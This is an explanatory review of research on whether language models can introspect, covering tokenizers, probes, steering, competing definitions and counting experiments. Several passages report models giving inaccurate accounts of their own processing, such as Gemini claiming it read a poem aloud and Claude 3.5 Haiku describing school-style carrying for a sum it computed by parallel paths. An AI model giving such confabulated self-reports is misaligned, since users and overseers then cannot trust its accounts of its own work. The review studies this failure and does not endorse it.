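# Whether language models can introspect on token-level facts and their own internal states

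## Tokens, hidden states and what counts as introspection

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Suppose a user asks a model how many tokens are in the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." and the model answers that there are exactly 14. This answer is plausible, because the sentence has twelve words, a comma and a full stop, but it is wrong. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran the sentence through the tokenizers of several models, the programs that cut text into tokens, and got 15, 16 or 18 depending on the model. The exchange here is invented, but the forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* describes real ones like it, in which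 models gave plausible counts that were right only by chance.

The mistake is odd because the model processed every one of those tokens on the way to the answer. Researchers study it as part of the larger question of whether language models can introspect. A self-report is what a model says, when asked, about its own states, processing or outputs. As a working definition, introspection is a self-report that is accurate because it depends, inside the model, on the state it describes. A confabulation is a plausible self-report that does not come from the state it describes. The two can look identical, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the question and the reply.

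### From text to tokens

The most common way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The tokenizer then uses fixed rules to split any new text into tokens from that vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which one of the company's tokenizers splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The rare name "tiktoken" becomes three tokens, while the common words stay whole and include the space before them.

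Each token has a numeric ID, and the model receives only these IDs, not the letters. Barolo gives this as the reason models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry".

Tokenizers also differ. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes from four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Even models from the same company can differ. Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7, and the same text can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026). The right answer to the user's question therefore depends on both the sentence and the model. A model that had learned its token counts from web pages about its predecessor would give the count for the predecessor's tokenizer.

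### From tokens to a reply

The model turns each ID into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer $l$ and token position $i$ there is one such vector, the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. Researchers can recover a good deal about the meaning and grammar of the text from these states by simple means, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes in its background section. A layer does two things. Its attention step lets each position draw on information from earlier positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

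$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

The running sum across layers is the residual stream. After the last layer $L$, the model takes the state at the final position $T$, rescales it, and multiplies it by a large matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h_T^{(L)})$$

The program converts the scores, or logits, into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the program nearly always draws the top-scoring token, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

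The reply "14" is therefore a continuation that scored well after the user's question. This arithmetic doesn't require the score for "16" to depend on how many positions the sentence occupies. Training might have created that dependence, but we would have to check whether it did.

### Reading and changing hidden states

Researchers mostly use three tools to investigate these questions. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses two of them in a small experiment. The prompt lists the word "apple" ten times, followed by a question about how often it appears. Each "apple" is one token, so the number of words equals the number of tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, outputs 8 every time.

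A linear probe is a linear function that researchers fit to predict some fact from a hidden state $h$. For a count $n$, it has the form $\hat{n} = w \cdot h + b$, where the researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit known examples. Venkatesh wrote 13 prompts with between 3 and 15 repeats and took the hidden state at the last token. For each layer, he fitted a probe on 12 prompts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every prompt. From the first layer after the embedding onward, the probes accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count. Such a result shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also rely on something that correlates with the count. Here, a longer list puts the last token later in the prompt, so the probe could be using position to predict the count.

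The logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, computing $W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h_T^{(l)})$ for some $l$ below $L$, to see which token scores highest there. On the apple prompt, no number ranks first until layer 13 of 16, where "12" does. From layer 14 to the end, "8" ranks first and the correct "10" stays in the top five. The lens can miss information that a middle layer holds in a form the output step cannot read. In this same model, the probe finds the count twelve layers before the lens ranks any number first.

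Steering changes the hidden state instead of reading it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, build a vector for a concept such as sushi by giving the model a short request to say something about sushi, recording the hidden state at that word, and subtracting the average state over a list of 32 nouns. They scale the difference to length one, which gives a direction $v$, and then add it during some unrelated conversation:

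$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, also multiply it by the size of the original state, so that a given $\alpha$ produces the same relative disturbance everywhere. Adding a concept's vector and then asking the model whether it notices anything is called concept injection, which comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Unlike a probe or the logit lens, this method can provide causal evidence. If the researcher changes the state but not the text, and the self-report changes, then the report depends on the state in some way.

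### Three kinds of question

Some questions are about the input as tokenised, such as how many tokens it contains, which letters are inside a token, or how long a line is. These token-level facts have exact answers that anyone with the right tokenizer can quickly check. The same kind of question matters in practice when a model has to judge how much room it has left in a long task. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the AI company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, with great precision.

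A model's answers about its current states are harder to check, because the researcher must know the state independently, usually by having set it. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) sets the state by quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory. The study asked models, with no further context, whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and what their bit-width was. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit versions answered differently, but the paper attributes this to a general loss of ability.

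Other questions concern the process that produced an answer. For *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. The explanation listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. The last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Checking a process report in full would require tracing the computation, but observing behaviour is sometimes enough. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes mechanistic self-descriptions, which concern features, circuits and parameters, from behavioural ones, which concern patterns in the outputs. To test a model's report that the user's suggestion is swaying its medical diagnosis, a researcher can vary the suggestion and see whether the diagnosis changes.

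There is little reason to expect that one general ability underlies all of these. For example, a model could count its tokens accurately and still give a fabricated explanation of how it counted them.

### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan offer the most permissive of these definitions. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state to the report. The model's story about writing the elephant poem fails this test, because imitation of human writers explains it far better than any link to what the model did. For an example that passes, they use temperature, a setting that a model cannot read. They had Gemini Pro 1.0 write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote a flat statement about the largest land animals and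 answered low. At 1.5 it wrote about stampeding hordes and "quivering scents" and answered high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. They did not measure how often this works, and they say that it sometimes fails.

Lindsey would not accept the temperature case. His definition has four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is true.
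- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to is accurate but ungrounded.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text it has already written. This is where the temperature report drops out, since the model worked from its own sentence.
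- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with an example in which researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and, because of the stimulation, finishes with "love". The answer is true and depends on the induced state through an internal route, but the model did not recognise that state before producing the word. Asking whether it notices any unexpected thought requires an extra step, because the tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey concedes that such designs give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

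Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must draw on internal states in a way that cues in the input could not replace. The second is second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this with programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its hidden states, even when it classifies the sentiment of a review, which nobody considers introspection. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large could be right nearly every time and still might not qualify, because nothing in it would represent the hidden state as a state.

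Part of this dispute is over which account of human self-knowledge the definition of introspection should follow. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by an inner sense or by higher-order thoughts, while others think people infer their own states much as they infer other people's. Comșa and Shanahan adopt an inferential view for their purposes, and Singh and colleagues aim their criticism at claims of inner monitoring. The definitions also classify the same results differently. Zou and colleagues, who adopt Lindsey's criteria, count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation. For Singh and colleagues, the same detection doesn't settle whether the second-order condition is met, and they admit that they have no direct test for that condition.

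Even if a model met every criterion above, we still would not know whether it has experiences. Comșa and Shanahan presume that their minimal case involves no experience, and Lindsey sets the question of subjective experience aside.

### The token count under each definition

The model might instead answer 16 for the fox sentence, which is correct for GPT-4o. It could get that number from the rule in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, since twelve words divided by three-quarters is 16. The same page's other rule, four characters to a token, gives 15 for the sentence's 60 characters, which happens to be correct for GPT-4. A model could also have memorised a count, such as the 11 tokens that OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* lists for a nine-word quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. None of this is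 introspection under any of the definitions. The three-quarters rule, for example, would still give 16 if the model's tokenizer cut the sentence into 18 pieces.

A model could also write out the pieces one by one, number them, and report the last number. If the pieces match its real tokens because its own processing supplied them, Comșa and Shanahan could accept the report on the same grounds as the temperature case. The report fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model reads the answer from text it has already written.

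The most favourable case is a model with an internal tally that directly raises the score of the right number. This satisfies Comșa and Shanahan and the first three of Lindsey's criteria. The fourth is doubtful, because turning a tally into a numeral closely resembles turning an impulse into "love". The case would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because anyone with the text and the tokenizer can compute the count, so a correct answer doesn't demonstrate privileged access. A tally of tokens is also a representation of the input, as sentiment is.

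Under the stricter definitions, a correct token count could hardly ever prove introspection. Asking models for token counts is still useful because the exact answer is known, so researchers can look for where a model's error arises.

A wrong count fails as introspection because it is inaccurate, but the model may still have the correct count internally. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked to count the ten apples, yet a probe can read the correct number, or something that varies with it, from nearly every layer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's underestimates of its remaining tokens may be a different kind of error. If they rise and fall with the true figure, they are grounded but miscalibrated. A user who sees only the number cannot tell either error from that of a model with no count at all.

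## What models get wrong about their own tokens

Few researchers have asked models the fox question under controlled conditions. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* describes informal trials in which models failed both that question and the reverse task of writing a sentence with a set number of tokens.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested token counting more carefully on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models summarised US government reports at target lengths of 100 to 400 tokens. The researchers fed each of 1,000 summaries back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. All three models came fairly close on short summaries, but their errors grew with length. Llama estimated word counts much better than token counts, perhaps because people write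 about word counts far more often.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, asked a similar question of six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs one disk at a time. A stack of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so solutions can get very long. After each attempt, the model estimated how many tokens its solution had taken. The estimates averaged about 24% too high when the model had written that the task might exceed its limits, and about 19% too low when it had not. A model reading from an internal count would have no obvious reason to err in opposite directions, so the estimates look more like impressions of how hard the task was. However, models wrote about exceeding their limits more often on bigger puzzles, and some models did so more than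 others, so these differences may explain some of the split.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models from late 2026 can say how many tokens a text contains, so it is unknown whether they still get this wrong.

### Writing to a set length

A model could also show that it keeps count of its tokens by stopping at a requested length. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a benchmark of length instructions and restated its targets in each model's own tokens, from 32 to 1,024. When told to hit the target exactly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other commercial models missed by 66% to 135% on average. A text cannot be more than 100% too short, so the averages above 100% must include a lot of overshooting. Results on the other instructions also suggest overshooting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100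 out of 100 when told to write at least a given number of tokens, but 51.5 when told to write at most that number.

A model that misses a length target may lack a count of its tokens, or it may have the count and still fail to steer towards the target. Xiao and colleagues paused each model at the end of every sentence and inserted the number of tokens used so far, which an outside program supplied. The share of Qwen3-8B's summaries that landed within ten tokens of the target rose from 15% to 58%, and Llama's rose from 6% to 41%. Qwen3-4B improved much less, from 12% to 21%. So at least two of the models could steer reasonably well once they had the count, and had been missing either the count itself or a form of it that they could use.

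In an earlier test of this kind, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024, *Can I understand what I create?*) asked seven models to write paragraphs with exact word counts from 50 to 149. In a separate run, they gave each paragraph back to the model that wrote it and asked, "How many words are there in the following paragraph?" GPT-4 passed on 3% of its 100 paragraphs, Qwen1.5-7B on 1%, and the other five models on none.

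These scores are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because the test compared each model's answer with the number of words requested rather than the number it wrote. In the paper's example, a model asked for 56 words later answered 63, which would be correct if it had written 63. The models did better when they had to use a chosen word a set number of times and then count it. GPT-4 passed 46% of those trials, and the others passed between 10% and 39%.

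By 2025, the best reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were close to human accuracy on simple counts of this sort. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this for o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they counted how often an item occurs in a text. Although the benchmark's full name mentions "token awareness", its tokens are mostly words or characters, not the pieces that a model's tokenizer produces.

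### Letters in a word

Letter counting is the most famous of these failures. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". Their ID numbers are 302, 1618 and 19772, according to a Reddit user quoted by Analytics India Magazine. The ID numbers don't show how many r's each token contains, so the model has to know that there are none in the first, one in the second and two in the third, and then add them up. FastML's *How many letters R in the word strawberry* compares this to asking how many e's there are in 77, which makes sense only after someone expands the number to "seventy seven".

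Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, gave eight models 10,000 words and asked for the count of every letter. Their prompt included the correct counts for "strawberry" as an example. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so on 63% to 74%. Most models erred mainly on letters that occur two or three times, usually counting too few, and rarely listed letters that weren't in the word.

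Small models can do much worse. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

The strawberry question is no longer a very informative test. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly when asked directly, and there are signs that developers had trained them on it. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still failed on slight variants, and Gemini failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. These are hand-picked screenshots, so they show that the failures persisted but not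 how common they were.

### Repeated symbols and lists

A string of identical symbols is a purer test of counting, because there is nothing to spell. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, ran this test on 205 models at Stanford University. They gave each model a string such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, asked how many items there were, and went through the lengths in ascending order. For each model, they then looked for a cut-off $\tau$ that divides the lengths $n$ into two regimes:

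$$P(\text{exact answer} \mid n) = \begin{cases} p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } n \le \tau \\ p_2 < \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } n > \tau \end{cases}$$

A model's counting capacity is the value of $\tau$ that makes the model's record of right and wrong answers most likely. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Across release years, the median grew only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

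The models lose count abruptly, with accuracy typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as their capacity. Many of the wrong answers are round numbers, and others differ from the truth by a round amount. For example, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its capacity were exactly 100 too low. Losing one's place in a long row would not produce that pattern.

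This is the closest thing to a token-count test on the stronger models of 2026. The strings alternate between one token for the item and one for the separator, so a model that could read off the number of tokens could halve it to get the number of items. Evidently, most models cannot do this for more than a few dozen items.

Models also miscount short lists of different words, and here the errors vary with the model. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, using the prompt "How many items are inside the brackets? Return only one integer." On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2 32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

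When asked for the length of a list, Qwen 2.5 32B tended to give even numbers for odd lengths. In one comparison, it was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists of 11. OLMo often answered with one of a few mid-sized numbers, and when Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was too low 99% of the time. Gemma 2 27B also favored even numbers, but Gemma 2 9B, from the same family, did not. If the list overloaded all these models in the same way, we would expect their mistakes to be more alike. A preference for even numbers looks more like a bias in choosing the answer than a failure to process the list, and probes can usually recover the right number from these models' hidden states when the answer is wrong.

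### How much tokenisation explains

The usual explanation for letter errors is that models never see letters. Some tokenizers have a single token that contains three r's, and *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* originally claimed that a model could give the right number only by memorising that fact about the token. Its author later withdrew this claim as too strong, because a model could memorise other things that lead to the right answer, presumably including the token's spelling. The author still holds that the model cannot count the characters in its input.

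Fu and colleagues tested this explanation on letters that occur exactly twice in a word. They compared cases where both copies are inside the same token, like the r's in "berry", with cases where they are in different tokens. The error rates were similar. The models could generally identify a letter that occurs once, so when two copies are in separate tokens, the difficulty seems to be adding them. Across words, errors also correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30).

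Ait Hou and colleagues got a similar result for lists. All seven models counted items more accurately in lists of random strings than in lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings take about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped, but the extra tokens did not make the task harder overall.

The best evidence for the effect of tokenisation comes from Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They had GPT-4o mini count the a's in strings of a's and b's, and changed the punctuation to control how the tokeniser grouped the letters. The model either answered directly or wrote out its steps first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 1,000 strings per condition.

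| Format of the letters | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, with steps | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run together, several per token | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Separated by spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Separated by commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quoted, one letter per token | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the longer strings, direct answers were nearly always wrong, however the tokenizer grouped the letters. Giving each letter its own token raised accuracy by less than two points, so something other than tokenisation was limiting accuracy. When the model wrote out its steps, the same change raised accuracy from 2% to 56%. The model does much of the counting in the written steps, so success then depends on whether it can name each letter correctly, which is harder when a token contains several letters.

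This makes the two sets of results compatible. Fu and colleagues asked for answers without any working, which is the condition where counting matters most. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark on which models averaged 50.3%, is consistent with this. It found that the length of the token containing a letter matters more for finding where the letter is than for counting it.

Tokenisation cannot explain a wrong token count, because tokens, unlike letters, are exactly what the model receives.

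### Written steps and code tools

Written steps help because the model can write down a running total and read it back at the next step. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reproduces a model's messy working on "strawberry". The model first calls it an 8-letter word, then lists the letters carelessly and gets nine. It reaches ten only when it numbers each letter, from S (1) to Y (10). Even then, it returns to its first guess and considers whether the question is about a different word.

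Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They suggest that a note such as "17 so far" is useful only if the model can find the seventeenth item again, and in a row of identical symbols nothing marks it. But among six open models that they studied more closely, reasoning more than doubled the capacity of one and cut that of another by 40%.

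Keeping a written count can make a model worse at producing text of a set length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that makes the model write a countdown as it produces the text. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average length error rose from 71% to 141%.

Code is more dependable, since a one-line Python script counts letters exactly. FastML describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing such a script without being told to. But the model may still have to type the text into the script, and it can make mistakes when the text is long. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of symbols into a tool call, both copied perfectly up to a few hundred items, then made the same kinds of error as in counting. A tool that reads the original text avoids this problem.

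A correct answer from a script is not a meaningful self-report, because the script would return the same number for text a person had typed, and the model's hidden states play no part in the count. Written steps are closer to a self-report because the model does the work itself, but they fail Lindsey's internality criterion, as the numbered pieces in the fox example do.

To count tokens, the script also needs the model's own tokenizer. If Claude Opus 4.7 used its predecessor's tokenizer, the script would count 5,039 tokens instead of 7,335 in one text that Willison measured, and nothing in the output would show the mistake.

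## The view that self-reports are learned text

One explanation for these errors is that a model answers questions about itself the way it answers any other question, by continuing the text as its training data would suggest. On this view, "14" is the kind of number that usually follows the fox question, and the reply would be the same whether or not the model had an internal count. The view also explains many correct self-reports, such as a model's statement that it is a transformer.

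### The training argument

GradientDissenter's forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect this. Developers first train a model to predict text that people, and sometimes other models, have written. They then fine-tune it on example replies, which it also learns to reproduce. The standard objective in both stages is to minimise the loss

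$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next in the training text. Suppose this text includes the fox question followed by "14", because some other chatbot once gave that answer. The loss falls when the model gives "14" a higher probability, even if the model's own tokenizer cuts the sentence into 16 pieces. If the model had an accurate internal count that favoured "16", training on this example would weaken the link between the count and the answer.

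GradientDissenter argues that in nearly all training text about introspection, the target answer is whatever the models in the training data would say. The worry is therefore that models may be unable to introspect, or may have the ability and still learn never to use it when someone asks.

The token-count failure fits this argument well. GradientDissenter thinks a model probably does "know" how many tokens it has received, because the number is a very salient property of the input and because developers can train models to count tokens fairly accurately and to keep to short limits. Yet the models in the post's trials failed to report it. Llama estimated word counts better than token counts, which also fits the argument.

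The post allows for several exceptions. Developers deliberately train models to answer some questions about themselves, which is probably the main reason models get any of them right. A model can memorise these answers without introspecting, but introspection might sometimes be an easier way to learn them, and the model might then use it to answer other questions. This could explain why some models can describe what developers have trained them to do.

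GradientDissenter considers reinforcement learning the most likely source of real introspection. The model writes its own replies, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward instead of teaching the model to match somebody else's text. If a question is too hard, admitting ignorance can earn more reward than making up an answer. A model that can detect its own ignorance doesn't have to memorise which questions it can't answer, so training may strengthen whatever internal signal helps it detect that ignorance.

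Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an internal signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku for whether it recognizes a name. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. Features that respond to well-known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch this circuit off. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during a question about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently claimed that he plays chess.

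So a reply can be learned text and still depend on an internal state. The model learned the words "I don't have enough information" from training, but an internal signal helps determine when it uses them. The signal is fairly crude, because it can misfire when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. GradientDissenter warns about this sort of shallow ability, where a model has learned to notice some gaps in its knowledge but cannot query its knowledge in other ways.

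Self-reports can also understate a model's abilities, because tests that rely on its answers will miss anything it can detect but has been trained not to report. Lindsey notes that some animals may introspect without language, and suggests that better tools for reading hidden states might reveal representations of a model's own states that don't appear in its answers.

### Objections to the training argument

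A commenter on the post doubts that models have an exact token count, because it is hard to see what part of training would produce one. Training a model to stay within a token budget would reward estimating the count, but an estimate to the nearest few hundred tokens would usually be enough.

The discussion also includes a comparison with human vision. Everyone has a large hole in their visual field and a pattern of blood vessels in front of the eye's light-sensitive cells, but people can't discover either by introspection. So an intelligent system can lack access to some very basic facts about its own processing. If token counts are like this, a model has no count to report and will give a plausible number instead. It would do the same if it had a count but had learned to ignore it, so we can't tell from the failure alone which explanation is right.

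The commenter suggests looking for the count with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into a large set of more interpretable features. The commenter guesses that features for token counts exist in some early layers but are mostly absent where the model does its more sophisticated reasoning, including its reasoning about introspective questions. The probes on the repeated word "apple" don't show whether this is right, since they may have been detecting position instead of a count.

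Another objection is that imitation can sometimes produce introspection. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations were often more faithful to their own current behaviour than to that of the model described in the training data, whereas mere imitation should have led them to describe the other model.

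This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour throughout. The finding therefore doesn't help much with the fox question, where the counts in the training text come from models with other tokenizers. It also concerns behaviour, which a model might describe accurately without access to the computation behind it. Still, it shows that learning from text about another model doesn't always produce reports about that other model.

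### Testing reports against probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared what models say about language with the probabilities the models assign to text, which researchers can measure exactly. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without training them further.

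The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For a pair $S_1$ and $S_2$, the direct measure of a model's preference is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

This is positive if the model is more likely to write the first sentence. The researchers then put the question in words, for example by asking which sentence is better English, 1 or 2. The second measure compares the probabilities of the two answers:

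$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \log P(\text{"1"}) - \log P(\text{"2"})$$

They asked each question with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, so that any overall bias toward answering "1" would cancel out. In three of the eight wordings, they asked what the model itself would produce, for example "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

Agreement between a model's answers about grammar and its probabilities is not enough to show introspection, although we would expect it if the model could read its own preferences. A model that has learned English will give "The keys are" a higher probability than "The keys is", and it will also say that the first is correct. Another model's probabilities will favour "are" too, so the first model's answer matches the other model's probabilities as well as its own.

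It isn't enough for a model's answers to match its own probabilities better than another model's, either. Two models with different training data will have picked up different quirks, and a model's quirks may affect both its probabilities and its answers without the one being a report of the other. The fair comparison is with a model that has nearly the same knowledge. For every pair of models A and B, Song and colleagues therefore calculated how well A's answers predict B's probabilities, and how similar the two models' probabilities are:

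$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) \quad \text{and} \quad r(\Delta\text{Direct}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

Here $r$ is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If models introspect, the first correlation should be higher when A and B are the same model than their similarity alone would predict.

The grammar experiment started with 1,048 sentence pairs, and the main analysis used the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. All the models did better than chance on both measures, their answers and their probabilities, so they could understand the questions. But a model's answers and probabilities often favoured different sentences. The agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 294 pairs, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities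 never exceeded 0.25.

Models with similar probabilities predicted each other better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. After controlling for similarity, a model's answers matched the probabilities of less closely related models slightly better than they matched its own. The analysis of only the largest models also found no advantage.

The second experiment was about predicting the last word of a sentence, such as choosing between "base" and "untrained" to complete a sentence about cosmetics that use olive oil. It used 1,000 items from Wikipedia, 1,000 from recent news, 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 random strings of words. On ordinary text, a model's answers and probabilities can agree simply because both are right, but the nonsense sentences and random strings have no correct answers. Again, similarity between models predicted the results, and knowing whether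 they were the same model didn't improve the prediction.

The closest comparison used OLMo models because their developers had trained several copies of each size on the same data in different orders. The table gives the average correlation between a model's answers and either its own probabilities or those of other OLMo models. None of the differences is statistically significant.

| Test material | Other OLMo models' probabilities | The model's own probabilities |
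|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

I would not put too much weight on the missing advantage in this table.

The copies' probabilities were so alike that the study found no significant difference between comparing a model with its copy and comparing it with itself. Even an introspective model's answers would therefore fit its copy's probabilities almost as well as its own, leaving little advantage to detect. The analysis also averaged over all the wordings, and most of those in the grammar experiment were questions about English rather than about the model itself, so answering them from knowledge of grammar isn't a failure to introspect.

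If a model could read its own preferences and used them to answer, the correlation between its answers and those preferences should be much higher than 0.13 or even 0.36. Song and colleagues conclude that models use real knowledge of grammar to answer questions about it, but that this knowledge is distinct from what they use when they write. This fits the learned-text view, since a model can learn what people say about grammar separately from learning to write grammatically.

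Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models, whose probabilities they couldn't access, might do better. Training might also matter, since Binder, Chua and colleagues reported privileged access in models they had trained to predict their own behaviour. In another apparent success, models trained to write insecure code later described their code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked that kind of code with such descriptions.

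### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The learned-text view also predicts that a model will describe a human method even when it has used a different one. Anthropic researchers found an example when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths. One produces a rough estimate of the sum, while another works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The model combines the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

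Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to give explanations by simulating ones that people had written. It had no such guide for doing arithmetic internally, so it developed its own method. Nothing in this process would have rewarded the model for making its explanation match its method.

The example is stronger evidence than a wrong token count because the researchers know something about what the model did. The sum is right and the explanation is plausible, so a user would have no reason to suspect a mismatch between the explanation and the computation. But this is a single case in one model, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The model could be doing some of what it describes in the part that the method misses, but its explanation would still leave out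 the parallel paths that the researchers found.

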